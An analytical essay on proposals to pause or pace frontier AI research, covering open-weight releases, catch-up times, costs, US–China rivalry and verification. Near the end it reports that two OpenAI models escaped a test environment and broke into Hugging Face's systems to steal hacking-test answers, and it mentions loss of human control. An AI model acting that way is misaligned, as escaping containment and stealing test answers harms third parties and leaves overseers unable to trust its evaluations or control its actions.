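Four days before the statement on pacing, technology companies published a letter defending wide access to AI. The release of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

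In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), several companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer can't recall them. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can, and that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure.

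Anthropic didn't sign, and replied on 27 July. Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed that they widen access and help competition. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

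Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories of the open-weights letter sell chips, cloud computing or products built on free models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their disagreement is about releasing models, so it is narrower than it looks. OpenAI signed the letter and also endorsed the statement on pacing. These positions are consistent, because a company can want to release existing models widely and slow work on the next ones.

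Other advocates of defensive AI doubt that anyone can contain these abilities for long. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, compares AI to malicious software rather than uranium because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends focusing on the services through which people use models, with identity checks, monitoring and security controls, and encouraging open-source tools for defenders. The paper criticises controls on chips and models, but its reasoning also applies to limits on research. If attackers will get an ability anyway, protecting their targets may be a better use of effort than delaying it.

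This approach has two weaknesses. Monitoring an online service does nothing to stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Defenders also have to act on what AI finds, and the maintainers of open-source software were already falling behind in 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued on security grounds that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A pause would help only if defenders used the time. Attackers and defenders would still use existing models to find flaws, so a pause would slow the problem's growth but not solve it.

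The case for restricting capability research is strongest for biology and old computer systems, where defences take longest to put in place. It is weaker for well-maintained software and for chemical weapons, where controls on ingredients work whichever AI model an attacker has.

### How long a restriction would last

People would still have access to existing models if the leading companies paused. If the lags measured in 2026 held, developers of open-weight models would match the paused companies' best models in roughly three to seven months. A 12-month pause would therefore protect people only from abilities nobody had built yet, and only if the open-weight developers stopped at the same level.

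Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, considers how quickly others might catch up, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued while the leader stood still, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years.

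The estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months per halving. For the developer with a tenth of the computing, this gives a range of 17 months to nearly four years. Progress might also slow during a pause, because researchers need computing for their experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use its control over chips to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

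How useful a pause in research would be depends on how long defences take to prepare. Software companies may need only weeks, and Anthropic gave some of them that time with Mythos Preview without stopping its research. Slower defences such as vaccines take years, and a pause by one company or country probably wouldn't last that long. Hacking is therefore a weaker reason to restrict research than its test results suggest, because early access can often give defenders the same time with less disruption to research. Biological risks are a better reason for a long restriction, but only if many countries take part.

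This premise doesn't fit rival states well. China's government has its own AI developers, so limiting American research would keep better models from the government only to the extent that those developers copy American work.

### Whether the costs are worth paying

If a one-year pause lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by half a percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives on average. But the pause might also delay research that leads to better medicine. About 60 million people die every year, and if that medicine would have prevented one in a thousand of those deaths for a single year, the pause would lead to 60,000 more deaths. Both the half-point reduction and the one-in-a-thousand rate are invented, and a small change in either would reverse the result.

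If the pause instead lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, it would save, on average, 40 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The medical harm from the pause would have to be more than 600 times larger to outweigh that, before counting future generations. The premise about the pause's harms is therefore much easier to defend in an argument about extinction than in one about security.

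A pause would also have economic and political drawbacks. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Critics including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration, suspect that companies want safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that these critics raised this objection to closer scrutiny of open models. The objection is weaker against a limit on only the largest training projects, because it would affect the leading companies first.

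Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve or forbid AI projects without owning any AI, as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. No neutral international body has that authority over countries, so an international restriction might lead governments to merge their projects or let one dominant state enforce the rules. Either outcome could concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands.

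Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is less worried about the economic cost of rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. This supports testing and oversight, but we can infer little from it about the cost of a pause, which would be meant to slow research.

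Of the three risks, biological weapons are the strongest reason to restrict capability research, because a pandemic could kill more people than any likely cyberattack. The risk from rival states is mostly another reason against restricting it.

### The rival-state objection

If the United States slowed down and China didn't, Chinese models might overtake American ones. The slowdown would then have reduced the risk of misuse but increased the risk of American military weakness. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

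Many people who take misuse seriously also worry that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. In his reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei called this his primary concern and ranked cyberattacks and biological attacks second. He wanted safety tests, tighter controls on chips, and action against distillation.

In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can while denying chips, tools and expertise to its rivals. They expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. They cite Germany, which broke the limits placed on its forces after the First World War without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which violated arms treaties during the Cold War.

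A pause in research might turn a country's lead into a deficit. In a hypothetical case, a country seven months ahead of its rival stops its research for 12 months. Both countries normally advance at the same speed, so the leader would have kept its seven-month lead without the pause. If the rival continues at that speed, it will be five months ahead when the pause ends.

| What happens during the 12 months | Rival's progress | Leader's position afterwards |
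|---|---|---|
| Only the leader stops, and the rival needs no help from its models | 12 months' worth | 5 months behind |
| Only the leader stops; the rival copies until it catches up, then advances at half speed | 9.5 months' worth | 2.5 months behind |
| Only the leader stops, and the rival can only copy | 7 months' worth | Level |
| Both stop | None | 7 months ahead |
| Both agree to stop, but the rival cheats for 3 months before the leader finds out and restarts | 3 months' worth | 4 months ahead |

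If the rival can advance on its own, the leader falls five months behind. Five months might make little difference to ships or aircraft, but it could matter in hacking, where models improve quickly.

The leader loses less if its rival advances partly by copying. For the first seven months, the rival can still learn from the leader's existing models. After that it has nothing left to copy, and if it then works at half its normal speed, it makes only two and a half months' progress in the remaining five months. It is uncertain how closely this matches China's situation, because nobody has established how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

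Competitors can also copy AI advances without distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining much about its methods. The release still showed competitors that training a model to reason at length before answering could work, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. They accept that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill.

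They also object to calling the competition a race, since there is no finish line at which one country wins. They think an American lead is worth having but doesn't justify abandoning ordinary safety regulation. Abiri similarly argues that a lead of a few months is too small a benefit to justify weaker safeguards, particularly when weakening them also exposes the leading country to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

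These are good arguments against removing safety rules to gain speed, but they give less support to a long pause by one country. If leads disappear quickly, a country gains little by racing, but it would also lose its lead soon after stopping. Arbel and Tokson do include measured pacing and international agreements among the options governments should consider.

A larger lead could also endanger the country that has it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how other governments might react if they believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage, one that would let it get its way indefinitely. A government that feared for its country's survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but the belief that it was close could be enough to cause an attack.

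They want the United States to show restraint by convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, rather than by slowing research. This would be hard because a promise made today might not bind a much more powerful government later, and its leaders or their aims might change. Scholars disagree widely about how likely a rival is to launch a preventive attack, and a seven-month lead alone probably wouldn't provoke one. The danger would grow if AI began to improve itself and the lead widened quickly. Moving as fast as possible, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, could then make the United States less secure.

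### What changes if both sides stop

A joint 12-month pause would remove much of the objection that restricting research lets rival states catch up, because the leading country would still be seven months ahead when research resumed. Both countries could use the pause to strengthen their defences. But each would have a reason to cheat, so the agreement depends on whether they can check each other's compliance.

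Imperfect inspections can still help. In the table, the rival cheats at full speed for three months, which shortens the leader's lead by three months. A rival that escaped notice for the whole year but could work at only a quarter of its normal speed would gain the same amount. Inspectors therefore need to find large violations quickly and keep any others small.

Dodge and Hochberg think that even this is impossible. The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training, because training at the frontier requires enormous numbers of chips. Their own proposal also depends on keeping track of chips, including those already sold, although refusing to sell a chip is much easier than inspecting it in another country.

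Carlsmith is more hopeful about restricting computing power than about restricting research on algorithms. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need a lot of power and are hard to hide. A small team working on better algorithms is much harder to find. Carlsmith compares the problem to enforcing the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale for years. Surveillance thorough enough to find every such team would itself be frightening, so Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain a pause for decades.

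Restarting research would be difficult too. An international body would have to decide whether a proposed system was safe, and its staff might need to see the developer's most valuable secrets to do so. If some staff secretly worked for a rival government, they could pass on those secrets and speed up an AI programme that the inspections were meant to restrain.

Whether governments would want an agreement depends on their incentives. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it could be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI and gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You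 have good reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

Dangers short of extinction may not give governments the same reason to cooperate. If rushing raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, a government that badly wanted to lead might accept the extra risk whatever its rival did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Biological risks may be an exception, since a pandemic could kill people in the winning country too. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-aided biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest.

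By September several AI executives wanted AI development to slow down. Pachocki wrote that no company could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay that month. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace meant, such as a limit on models' abilities or on the computing used to develop new ones. Outsiders would then have to check compliance, and the government would have to remove legal obstacles and impose the agreement on companies that refused to join. The science of checking compliance is still at an early stage.

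Neither government accepted the idea. Leicht and Singer report that President Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". They think China's position could change if its companies saw similar dangers in their own models. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could make a pact without trusting each other if the pact had agreed warning signs and enforceable limits.

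At a summit in Washington later in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it doesn't limit research. Development continued, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### How security and extinction arguments fit together

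Carlsmith argues for restraint mainly because AI might escape human control, but he guesses that other risks, including biological weapons, strengthen the case. Misuse is already happening and is easier to observe than loss of control. Companies can describe the attackers they catch, and researchers can test a model's hacking skill, but nobody can observe a superintelligent system's behavior before it exists.

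More people believe in these risks than in the risk of extinction. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national-security specialists, respondents most often named misuse among their top three threats, while most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still support a restriction to prevent a pandemic or a long power cut.

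Public support for slowing AI development is broader still. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The blogger josefely cites the poll in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) and mentions friends who want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as lost jobs. Since respondents may have had similar reasons, the poll is poor evidence that people are worried about security in particular.

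However, companies can limit misuse without restricting research, because an attacker needs access to a model. If attackers are the only concern, a company can keep developing its models but offer them only to vetted customers or block dangerous requests. Improving these safeguards weakens the security case for stopping the research.

Limits on release help much less if the model itself is the danger. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test. One of the two was an unreleased research system. According to Axios, the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training.

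Unreleased models can also add to misuse, because thieves might steal the weights or competitors might learn that a new method works. A company can reduce both dangers by improving its security and keeping its methods secret. Those measures might fail against a determined government, in which case not building the model would be safer.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't choose between the two arguments. It says society might need time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", and doesn't mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought this was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking or machines replacing humanity. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reproduces the statement and Soares's criticism,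 defends the vague wording as a way to get more people to sign.

According to a count in the same post, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many were senior, so the statement is good evidence that some people who build these systems are seriously worried, though it can't show what most of their colleagues think.

It is easier to agree to prepare for a slowdown than to agree on when to begin one, because a commitment to prepare can be worded vaguely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that there are many reasons to slow development, but bases its proposals on existential risk. People with different reasons for a slowdown would also want to end it at different times. If tests showed that safeguards and better defences had made misuse rare, people worried mainly about hacking or weapons would have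 little reason to keep supporting a slowdown, while those worried about extinction might want to continue it for years.
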